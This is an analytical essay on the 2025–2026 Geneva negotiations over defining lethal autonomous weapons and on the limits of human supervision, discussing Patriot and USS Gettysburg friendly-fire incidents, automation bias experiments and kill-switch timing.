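| Judge that an object is a lawful target | People, in advance and for the type of radar | Excludes weapons that only match patterns |

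The word "select" has a similar problem. Sari writes that in 2018 the United Kingdom said systems such as the Phalanx gun could detect a target from parameters a controller had specified, but could not both detect and select one by their own reasoning. If selecting requires that kind of reasoning, the Phalanx is not autonomous even in automatic mode, although it chooses which incoming missile to shoot at. Israel's proposal to add "independently" might have had much the same effect.

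### The repair

On the last day of the September session, the chair proposed wording from the ICRC. It restored "identify" to the list of functions and defined it as searching the surroundings for possible targets and checking whether anyone or anything there fits an existing profile. Under a further sentence, a system could still count as autonomous even if a human operator had set its targets or the parameters of the profile.

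This was quite a change for the ICRC, which in March had used "identify" for determining the profile. It had prepared for the change in May, when it told delegations that it still preferred a single term but that, if the group wanted two, identification had to mean looking for and discovering an object that fits the profile. The compromise used the word the United States and its allies wanted, with a meaning that still covered the Harpy.

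Some delegations responded positively, while others wanted more discussion. France warned that an attempt to define "identify" could fail in the same way as the attempt to define "lethal", and asked to keep the definition broad.

The chair's GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 kept only part of the compromise. It describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The draft leaves out the ICRC's definition of "identify".

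The added sentence still rules out the most damaging reading, because if people may set the parameters, setting them can't be something the machine has to do. But the draft leaves open which of the other meanings applies. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few participants at an online meeting for observers in January 2026 thought the sentence did not resolve their concerns about the word.

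Sari reports that in March 2026 some delegations had the opposite concern, that the sentence could extend the definition to fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which forces can use lawfully. A person who chooses a particular ship or tank as the target for one of these missiles also, in a sense, sets the target's parameters. By June the chair had reworded the draft so that a system could still fall under the definition if a human determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The chair had also added an exclusion for systems whose specific targets the attacking personnel determine. In August the ICRC called the result "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it.

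The legal meaning of "identify" is the least settled. At the May 2025 consultation, Japan asked whether deciding that something is a military objective belongs to identification or to selection. Sari writes that in March 2026 some delegations welcomed the return of "identify" because they thought it strengthened the link with the rule of distinction. A government could argue from this that its weapon is not covered because it only matches patterns and never identifies anything in the legal sense. That argument would be weak, since the December draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations. It would be odd to limit the definition to machines that make a judgement the same draft assigns to people.

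Sari would return to the phrase "select and engage", with "select" including identification. He doubts that anyone can cleanly separate identification from selection, and would rather ask which parts of choosing a target people do before launch and which they leave to the machine. This seems the better question for supervision too, since a supervisor needs to know what the machine will decide after launch.

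### Software that recommends targets

Some military software finds targets without being part of a weapon. The US programme Project Maven uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite pictures for analysts. Israel's Habsora, also known as the Gospel, reportedly combines telecommunications, imagery and location data. According to the reporting that Sari draws on, it might check whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address before generating an alert. Armed forces reportedly also use AI tools to rank targets.

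Lawyers call these tools decision-support systems. They may do much of the identification and sometimes a good part of the selection, but people still decide whether to strike. The ICRC and Sari therefore treat them separately from autonomous weapons. Sari notes that at least one human decision always comes between a decision-support system's output and the use of force.

The human decision to approve a target may involve very little judgment. Sari writes that some tools inform a choice that remains open, while others may leave the operator only to confirm the machine's output, and that automation bias (the tendency to accept such output without enough checking) makes this worse. Suppose software finds a building, links it to an enemy commander, and puts it at the top of a list. An officer approves it after 20 seconds, and a missile flies to the coordinates. This attack involves no autonomous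 weapon under the Geneva definition, because a person determined the target.

Delegations in Geneva have raised a version of this problem. If selection means final approval, a system can fall outside the definition because a person approves the machine's proposals without scrutiny. Sari thinks a broad reading of "select" would deal with this. That reading would help to show how much of the choice the machine had made, but the definition would still cover only systems that act without intervention by a human operator. A government could say that pressing "approve" is an intervention.

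If the force removed the approval step and connected the software directly to a launcher, the combination would probably meet the definition, because the definition covers weapons and components that work together. This could be true even if the software found and ranked targets exactly as before.

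## Engagement as a separate function

When a force connects targeting software directly to a launcher, a machine can start an engagement without waiting for a person. Even when a person chooses the target, they can leave the timing and circumstances of the strike to a machine. Governments argued about this in the last week of the Geneva talks. Engagement gets less attention than selection, perhaps because it seems to follow automatically once someone has chosen the target.

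### Where engagement starts and ends

Suppose a commander authorises a strike on a parked rocket launcher at 10:00. The crew releases a missile at 10:06. At 10:09 its seeker finds the launcher and the missile begins its final approach, and it hits at 10:10. Engagement could start at 10:00, 10:06 or 10:09. It usually ends at impact, though it arguably ends at the last moment when someone can still turn the missile away.

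The point at which engagement starts affects what a rule on engagement would require. If it starts with authorisation, a commander can control it by signing an order. If it starts with the final approach, someone must still be able to act then, through a working link to the missile.

The most useful starting point is the commitment to strike, when the weapon stops searching or waiting and begins to apply force. A person makes that commitment by firing a rifle or releasing an unguided bomb. With a drone that circles for an hour before diving at its target, a person launches the drone, but the commitment comes later, when software triggers the dive.

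*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for Article 36, describes a three-part process. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a specific time and place if certain conditions hold. The process runs inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part. People may set the size of the envelope, but the sensor data determine where inside it the force lands.

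### Choosing the target but not the moment

Either a person or a machine can select the target, with the other starting the engagement. An air-defence computer may pick the most urgent of several incoming aircraft and wait for an operator to fire. Alternatively, planners may send a munition after a particular command vehicle, and the munition waits near a road and attacks when the vehicle appears.

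Selection determines what the weapon is supposed to hit, but who else gets hurt depends largely on the time and place of engagement. Planners can judge that a command vehicle is a military target, but they can't know who will be next to it when the munition strikes. The vehicle could be on an empty road at three in the morning or beside a school bus at eight.

Decades ago, the US Army was working on weapons that split the job this way. CNAS describes a missile that was meant to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentrated group of targets selected by an operator. Each submunition would then find and attack an armoured vehicle in the group, so the submunitions would determine which vehicles were hit and exactly when.

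*Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the expert group, distinguished weapons by what the operator intends when activating them. In some weapons, autonomous functions help carry out the operator's intent to strike a specific target or group. Others select and engage targets although the operator had no specific target or group in mind. Under this distinction, it seems to make no difference whether the munition strikes the command vehicle after 30 seconds or after two days.

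### The drone that loses its link

The most common example of a person selecting a target and a machine engaging it is a drone that attacks a target its operator has marked. Suppose an operator watching a road through the drone's camera sees soldiers loading ammunition into a lorry. She draws a box around the lorry on her screen and commits the drone to the attack. The drone is 900 metres from the lorry and flies at 30 metres per second, so it needs 30 seconds to get there. After ten seconds, jamming cuts the radio link. The drone flies the last 600 metres without contact with the operator, comparing each video frame with the one before to keep the box on the lorry.

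The operator was looking at the lorry half a minute before impact when she decided that it was a military target, that the likely harm to civilians was acceptable, and that the attack should start immediately. By contrast, the officer who sent a drone to search for buses never saw the bus it hit.

Much can still change in the 20 seconds after the link fails. At 50 kilometres per hour, the lorry could travel nearly 300 metres, perhaps into a market. Civilians could walk up to it, or the soldiers could surrender. The software could also lose the lorry and continue with a different one.

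The operator could stop the attack during the first ten seconds if the drone accepts an abort command, but no one can stop it after that. Engineers can program the drone to break off when it loses the link or can no longer confirm that it is tracking the same object, but they have to do so in advance. Breaking off whenever the link fails would be safer for civilians, but it would also let the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer.

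Operators and software divided the work similarly in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields that Just Security describes. Aircraft parked on a military airfield are a fairly easy case, because they are unlikely to move in the last few seconds and few civilians are likely to be near them. A lorry on a public road is much harder. Just Security's account covers only what the software could do after losing the link, so it doesn't establish how many drones finished their attacks alone.

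Public claims in Geneva in 2026 were less specific. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the expert group on 31 August that reports of battlefield use and testing of autonomous weapons were rising, including reports of systems that could detect and kill people autonomously. The source is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), machine-made transcripts that may contain errors. The coalition also mentioned reports of civilian casualties but did not name a conflict or a weapon. Ukraine's delegate asked the group to consider realistic scenarios of use but did not describe any.

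Türkiye was more concrete about lost links on 1 September, when its delegate said that some systems must keep enough autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves under jamming or cyber attack, according to the United Nations transcript. She was asking for looser limits on changes to a weapon's settings, but the same military need explains why an armed force would want a drone to continue after losing contact with its operator.

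In the US scheme, the marked drone is semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selection and engagement decisions rather than on the weapon's sophistication. Fire-and-forget weapons, which need no further guidance from the crew after launch, also count as semi-autonomous. This classification seems reasonable for a 30-second flight, but is less convincing for a drone that could lose the lorry, circle for six hours, find it again in a town and attack it there, even though a person would have selected the same lorry in both cases.

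### Brazil's objection to the exclusion

The same problem arose in Geneva with draft paragraph 25(a), because of an exclusion the chair had added by June. A weapon did not count as autonomous if "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determined the specific target or group of targets. This excluded the drone whose target was the marked lorry, but not the bus-hunting drone, for which the officer had only described a type of target.

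On the morning of 31 August, Brazil said that this exclusion went too far. Brazil understood the exclusion to be meant for fire-and-forget weapons, which have long existed. These operate for a relatively short time, so their operators have a better idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. But the draft could also exclude a munition that searches for one specific target for hours or even days while conditions change. Brazil argued that such a munition raises effectively the same problems as an autonomous weapon, and was particularly worried about munitions designed to attack people. It proposed that the exclusion apply only if personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

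Ireland supported Brazil that afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Cuba had objected more broadly that morning that determining a target during planning does not guarantee meaningful human control during selection and engagement.

### Must people determine the moment?

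The chair responded on Monday afternoon by adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. He said this addressed the "temporal concern" about systems that stay dormant long after people have set their targets.

The addition would have broadened the definition. Türkiye explained that a system could previously fall outside the definition if people determined its target, but would now also have to meet a timing condition. Its delegate expected the change to bring in loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems that choose their own firing moment, and she opposed it. Pakistan agreed about the effect but welcomed it. Its delegate called the addition the most important improvement in the text, because a system that decides when to strike over an extended period would still count as autonomous.

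Much of the opposition was practical. Singapore understood the phrase to require an operator to specify the exact time of the strike, which isn't possible even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes, because targets move. India said the same about cruise missiles. Japan complained that the phrase was very specific in one sense and ambiguous in another, since it was unclear what "engagement" covers.

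According to Tuesday's United Nations transcript, China's delegate warned that the new condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. He said that passively activated weapons, which their targets set off, have existed since the First World War, and that an operator cannot determine beforehand when one will engage. China preferred to say that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account", depending on the operational context, or else to delete the reference to it.

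China was right that no one can know when a vehicle will drive over a mine, but the change could only affect weapons that already met the main part of the definition by being able to identify, select and engage targets. A simple contact mine arguably does not identify or select anything, so it would fall outside the definition regardless of the exclusion. Even if it did meet the main part, the original exclusion would rarely have exempted it, because people who lay mines don't usually have one specific vehicle in mind. The objection works better for homing missiles and torpedoes, where a crew chooses a specific target and the weapon then has to find it.

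Israel's delegate objected on principle on Tuesday, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. In Israel's view, a human has already made the critical judgement once personnel have determined a specific target.

This argument is persuasive for the marked lorry, where the operator judges the target and its surroundings at almost the same time as she commits the drone. It is much weaker for a munition that searches for a command vehicle for two days. The vehicle may remain a lawful target throughout, but the planners' judgement about nearby civilians could be out of date within minutes.

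India and Singapore pointed out that a later paragraph already covered limits on such things as duration and area, which could be a reason not to deal with this in the definition. However, those measures were written for weapons within the definition, so they would not apply to a munition that the exclusion removes. France reminded the group that IHL still applies to weapons outside the definition, and the chair agreed. The practical dispute was therefore about whether munitions that search for a specific target for a long time need the additional measures.

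### Circumstances, timing, or anticipation

The United Kingdom proposed replacing "moment" with "circumstances". Its delegate noted that mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions often have no predetermined moment of engagement, if engagement means the weapon meeting its target. The UK was mainly concerned with whether the circumstances around the engagement could feed into the weapon's autonomous functioning. Brazil preferred this wording to the chair's because it cared more about operational circumstances than the precise time. Germany, France, Ukraine, Canada, Denmark, Greece and several others also supported or leaned towards it.

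The United States found "circumstances of engagement" hard to understand and suggested "the timing of the attack" instead. The exclusion already referred to people who plan or carry out an attack, so the US thought "attack" would fit better and be narrower than "engagement". It thought planners might not know the exact moment of an attack but should actively consider timing and set parameters for it. Japan preferred this version. The US wording did not settle whether every engagement is also an "attack" in the legal sense.

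On Tuesday, Singapore's delegate proposed a third alternative, that personnel determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". He objected to using "determine" for the circumstances because no one can determine the weather or what an adversary will do, and personnel can only know the circumstances they intend or expect. South Korea, which had suggested "anticipated or general circumstances" on Monday, supported him.

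Brazil rejected this because it thought the wording would defeat the purpose of the addition. It did not want the exclusion to apply merely because people had determined a target, even if they knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. Brazil's concern seems justified, because planners can take expected circumstances into account and still send a munition to search for a target for two days. But Singapore was also right that a duty to "determine" circumstances would be impossible to meet if read literally. Requiring the expected circumstances to remain reliable until impact would have come closer to what both wanted, though someone would still have had to decide how reliable they needed to be.

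The table compares how the proposals would apply to two weapons, assuming both meet the rest of the definition. "Covered" means the weapon counts as autonomous. The entries are likely readings, since the group did not settle how each phrase would apply.

| Condition added to the exclusion | Proposed or supported by | Drone that dives onto a marked lorry within 30 seconds | Munition that hunts one vehicle for two days |
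|---|---|---|---|
| None | Israel, Türkiye | Not covered | Not covered |
| "and the moment of engagement" | The chair, Pakistan | Not covered if an approximate moment is enough | Covered, unless a long time window counts as a "moment" |
| "and the timing of the attack" | United States, Japan | Not covered | Unclear, because a two-day window might count as timing |
| "circumstances of engagement" | United Kingdom, Brazil | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
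| "and take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack" | Singapore, South Korea | Not covered if the operator considered them | Not covered if the planners considered them |

Belgium worried about adding any such condition because, its delegate said, the new wording could exclude autonomous weapons as soon as a human predetermined the target along with the circumstances or timing of the engagement. But the shorter exclusion would also have removed those weapons and others, so Belgium's worry is an argument against having the exclusion at all.

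Bangladesh objected that personnel who gave a weapon a broad time window could arguably claim to have determined the moment, even though the weapon still decided when to strike within that window. It wanted the exclusion to depend on meaningful human determination of both the specific targets and the decision to engage, but was prepared to accept the term "circumstances".

### One convoy or three soldiers

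The exclusion also applied to groups of targets, which made it harder to say how much a person had to choose. The chair wanted "specific group of targets". The ICRC asked for "group of specific targets" because it feared that "group" could otherwise mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. The chair replied that the ICRC's wording would treat each member of the group as an individual target, making the word "group" redundant.

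Pakistan explained that the exclusion could cancel the rest of the paragraph because people often define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "vehicles of this type in this area" counted as a specific group, a weapon released against a broad profile would fall outside the definition, even though the paragraph was meant to include it. Pakistan preferred to mention only a specific target or targets, and Mexico proposed similar wording.

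After talking to the chair, Norway offered an interpretation on Tuesday in which a specific target could be one enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate. A specific group could be a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, even if no one had singled out the individual tanks. But if an operator named enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, they would not form a specific group, and the weapon would stay within the definition.

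Norway gave an operator less credit for naming three individuals than for pointing at 30 tanks because the tanks are together in space and time. An operator who can see the convoy also knows something about the road and who else is on it, but she may know much less about the surroundings of three people in different places. Norway's interpretation therefore includes some of the circumstances of engagement in the meaning of "group". Norway did not think this was enough by itself, and it also supported the UK's wording.

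Norway's example does not make clear whether a weapon may pursue individual tanks once the convoy has scattered. Just Security's hypothetical drone swarm had the same problem.

### The adopted text

Paragraph 25 remained open until late in the week. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair asked delegations on Thursday 3 September not to discuss it yet because he was still working on the wording.

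The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, defines an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The weapon must do all this with no operator stepping in, and must engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari, who quotes the full definition in his post for EJIL: Talk!, calls it a mixed success and expects the questions it leaves open to return in future negotiations.

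The words about loss of life describe the engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said in the understandings he recorded on Friday that "is capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". A system therefore only has to be able to kill, and it still counts if a particular strike damages a vehicle and hurts no one. Paragraph 25(b) also confirms this.

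He noted that the group had considered proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. China had wanted to limit the definition to systems designed primarily to kill people, partly to exclude systems whose main function is to mark or illuminate targets. When China raised this on Monday, the chair responded with the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon.

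The chair also recorded his distinction between a "specific group of targets" that personnel have determined, such as one formation, and a class within which the system works out what to strike. This answers most of Pakistan's objection, since people can no longer create a specific group just by describing a type of target. But the chair did not repeat Norway's requirement that the targets be close together in space and time, and did not say what happens if a formation breaks up.

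None of the understandings he recorded mentions the moment, timing or circumstances of engagement. He put the text on the screen without reading out the exclusion, so the transcript does not settle whether determining the target is enough. The report's adoption by consensus does not settle it either, because Türkiye had opposed the extra condition and Pakistan had praised it, yet neither blocked the result.

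The main part of the definition treats engagement as a separate requirement. Software that finds and selects targets but cannot apply force does not qualify. A weapon that cannot fire until an operator approves the shot does not qualify either. But a weapon that can fire without approval still qualifies when its crew has set it to wait for approval.

The exclusion works differently, at least in the version that delegations debated on 31 August, because it depends on what personnel do in a particular attack. If they pick a specific lorry, a drone that could have found its own target falls outside the definition for that attack. A person's choice of target therefore takes a weapon outside the definition even if the weapon could have chosen for itself, but her control over engagement does so only if the weapon cannot attack without her. If the exclusion has no condition on timing or circumstances,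 a munition could spend two days searching for one chosen vehicle, with no one able to call it back, and still not count as an autonomous weapon.

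## Supervising a weapon while it operates

A supervisor can call a weapon back only if she learns in time that something is wrong and her command still reaches the weapon. Real-time supervision is therefore a loop in which the weapon transmits data about what it is doing, the supervisor sees the data, understands it and decides whether to intervene, and the weapon carries out any command she sends.

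Suppose the officer whose drone searches for buses stays at her screen this time. The drone finds a bus and starts a 20-second countdown before it dives. She has to notice the countdown, see that the passengers are civilians, decide to stop the attack and press the right button. The signal then has to reach the drone while it can still pull up.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
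| The weapon reports | Working sensors and a link to the supervisor | Jamming cuts the link, or the picture arrives late |
| The supervisor perceives | A readable display, and her attention at that moment | She is dealing with another alarm, or no longer expects one |
| She understands | Time, training and some knowledge of the surroundings | She sees the symbol for a missile and has no other way to check it |
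| She decides | Authority to stop the attack herself | She waits for permission, or assumes that someone else will act |
| She sends a command | Clear controls and a link back to the weapon | Her command has a different effect in the mode the weapon is in |
| The weapon obeys | A stop function that works at that stage of the attack | The weapon is too close to the target to turn away |

All six steps have to work. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole loop succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). Real failures tend to occur together. For example, a jammer can block both the report and the command, and a tired supervisor is likely to be worse at both noticing and understanding.

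### How much time a supervisor has

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, so it will hit in 50 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and one person handles them in turn, she has about 5 seconds for each.

The supervisor doesn't have the whole 50 seconds to decide. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away to be safe from debris. The missile would cover those last 3 kilometres in 10 seconds, so she can't use that time. An interceptor flying at 600 metres per second needs 5 seconds to fly that far, and the radar and software may need another 5 to track and classify the missile. That leaves her 30 seconds for one missile, or 3 seconds each for ten.

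Tripling the missile's speed to 900 metres per second cuts her time to a ninth. The missile would hit in just under 17 seconds, and the interceptor and the software would take as long as before, leaving her about 3 seconds for a single missile. She could press a button in that time, but she could hardly find out whether the object was an airliner.

A supervisor has much more time when a weapon searches slowly over open sea. If a munition flying at 40 metres per second detects a ship 20 kilometres away, its supervisor has more than eight minutes before it reaches the ship, so a satellite delay of a second or two hardly matters. She can compare the contact with shipping data, ask a patrol aircraft to look, or tell the munition to circle.

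According to Varella, Ireland argued at the May 2025 consultation that places with few civilians, such as the open sea, might require less direct control than towns. That seems right as far as the risk to civilians goes, but supervision is also harder in towns, where Ireland thinks it is needed more. A drone flying through a town at 30 metres per second might not detect a vehicle until it comes round a corner 500 metres away. The supervisor would then have about 17 seconds before the drone reached the vehicle, and far more to check than at sea.

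A person supervising many weapons can run short of time even when each weapon acts slowly. Suppose one person supervises 12 drones, and each needs her attention about six times an hour, at random moments. If she spends 40 seconds on each request, she is busy for 48 minutes of every hour. Because some requests arrive close together, the average wait before she looks at one is 80 seconds, according to a standard queueing formula. With 14 drones the average wait is 280 seconds, and with 15 the queue grows without limit.

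If these drones strike 30 seconds after finding a target unless she stops them, many strikes will be over before she has seen the request. If they wait for her approval, no one will be hit before she has seen the request, but some targets will escape. Her commander may then be tempted to switch from approval to a veto. Varella reports that the Interagency Institute, a think tank, warned at the same consultation that human control can be meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits.

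### When the link fails

A supervisor needs one link to receive images from the weapon and another to send commands back. An enemy can jam either link, hills or the horizon can block it, and relays add delay. If the delay is one second each way, a drone diving at 50 metres per second is 50 metres beyond where her screen shows it, and it will travel another 50 metres before her command arrives.

If the communications link fails completely, no one is supervising the weapon. It then holds its fire, continues the attack or breaks it off, depending on how people set it up beforehand.

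A supervisor may also not know that the systems informing her are failing. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. A person ordered the shots, so this was not an autonomous attack, but the crew relied on electronic reports much as a weapon's supervisor would. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network US ships and aircraft use to share data, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends aircraft a radio query and expects a coded reply, had also failed repeatedly in the weeks before.

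The sailors on watch didn't know the IFF was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". They then mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. A missing IFF reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the equipment works, but that night it was mainly evidence of a fault on the ship.

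The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship. Because the captain himself approved the shot, a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented the mistake.

US and allied forces have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the Iran war, and a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Associated Press). The military was still investigating the December shooting, and it is unclear how much automation contributed to either incident.

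### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led an Army study of what went wrong in Iraq.

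In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

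The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

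The crew therefore had little independent information with which to correct the software. Even the missing IFF reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the fault behind it had already led the software to classify the aircraft as a missile.

Official accounts disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. The crew could do little more in 10 seconds than accept or reject the classification, though a minute might have given them time to call the neighbouring battery. The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early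 and trust the system.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, the supervisors shot down the Tornado while doing what the Army asked of them.

Commanders responded by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping launchers on standby, apparently so that people would take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed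 it, killing the pilot.

In this case the weapon received the command and carried it out. The director either did not know or had forgotten what "ready" would do in that mode. Switching the launchers to standby had let people veto an engagement, but it also meant that "ready", a routine order to prepare, would make the launchers fire.

### What the investigators made of the numbers

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that phase of the war, according to Hawley. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered the shootings in the context of the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

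The two figures are compatible. If software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. Alongside nine real alarms, that would make nearly a third of all alarms false. A crew told that its system is 99.99% accurate would probably not expect this. There were actually more opportunities for error, because many batteries could observe the same flight. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations.

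The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it already had in exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, with crews the Army had trained to trust the software. It thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and it called for more operator involvement and control.

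An Army briefing after the war found that the Army had trained Patriot control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The crews were therefore less prepared for the part of the job that would have exposed the software's mistakes.

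### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people trust algorithms too much or too little in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a target in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on them too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to an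 AI system could therefore lead some supervisors to trust it too much.

Military personnel, rather than the general public, will supervise these weapons, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, which gives mild support to the idea that training can help. But the cadets were volunteers, half of them finished the survey in 12 minutes or less, and reconsidering a survey answer is very different from stopping a missile launch. The experiment also can't establish that military education caused the difference.

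Better software doesn't necessarily make supervision easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People seem to stop looking for mistakes when they rarely see any.

Better software can reduce the number of mistaken attacks even if it makes supervisors less vigilant. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks and its supervisor catches half of the mistakes, so one attack in 200 goes wrong. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one in 1,000, but the supervisor trusts the weapon more and catches only a tenth of the mistakes. About one attack in 1,100 now goes wrong. The supervisor contributes much less than before, though, and a government that described her as the main safeguard would be misleading people.

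Supervisors can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even a supervisor with well-calibrated trust must be paying attention when the weapon makes a rare mistake. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The result is old and the task was deliberately dull, but supervising a reliable weapon may be fairly dull too.

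The general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant through long, uneventful periods. He adds that people who have not been controlling a system themselves take longer to notice a problem and to work out what to do about it. A supervisor therefore has to spend part of the minute of panic understanding the situation before deciding anything.

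This weakens the case for supervising a slow search over the sea. Eight minutes is long enough to check a ship, but the supervisor may have watched empty water for nine hours first. An alarm that sounds when the munition finds something would help, but not if the munition fails to recognise it as unusual.

Much of this evidence is old, and Kahn and colleagues note that there is still little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. It would be useful to measure trained crews' performance over a full shift with current weapons and displays, which a survey experiment can't do.

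### What a stop function can do

The draft text that governments discussed in Geneva in 2026 listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among its control measures. Human Rights Watch argued in a statement to the May 2025 consultation that the value of such a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has to intervene.

A supervisor may have only seconds to stop an attack. Suppose a drone dives at 50 metres per second and needs 100 metres to pull up. Its camera image takes one second to reach the supervisor, she takes two seconds to react, and her command takes one second to reach the drone. The drone travels 200 metres in those four seconds, so she can prevent the strike only if the danger appears when the drone is at least 300 metres, or six seconds, from impact. If a child steps into the road five seconds before impact, she cannot stop the strike in time, even though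 the stop button works as designed.

According to the United Nations transcript, India's delegate said on 1 September 2026 that deactivating or neutralising these weapons, particularly in a timely manner, might not always be possible because it depends on the weapon's design. India wanted less prescriptive wording and pointed out that a force might instead redirect a weapon to another target. Spain supported keeping the reference to timely deactivation, and Italy wanted to keep the provision as additional protection. The United States doubted that such a measure would always be necessary to implement the rules on attacks.

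India is right about some weapons. No one can stop a munition that has no data link, and any weapon eventually gets too close to its target to turn away. But a manufacturer can often add a data link to a munition that circles for hours, though the link adds weight and expense, and an enemy may detect or jam its signal. When supervising such a munition is "not possible", the reason may be that the buyer chose to go without a link.

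India objected to a duty that some weapons could not meet, and Human Rights Watch warned that people could remain unprotected even when a weapon met it. Both concerns suggest that a useful rule would specify how late in an attack the stop function must work. France came close to India's position at the May 2025 consultation. Varella reports that France said people would sometimes need to control a weapon more directly while it operates, for instance by switching it off, but only where feasible.

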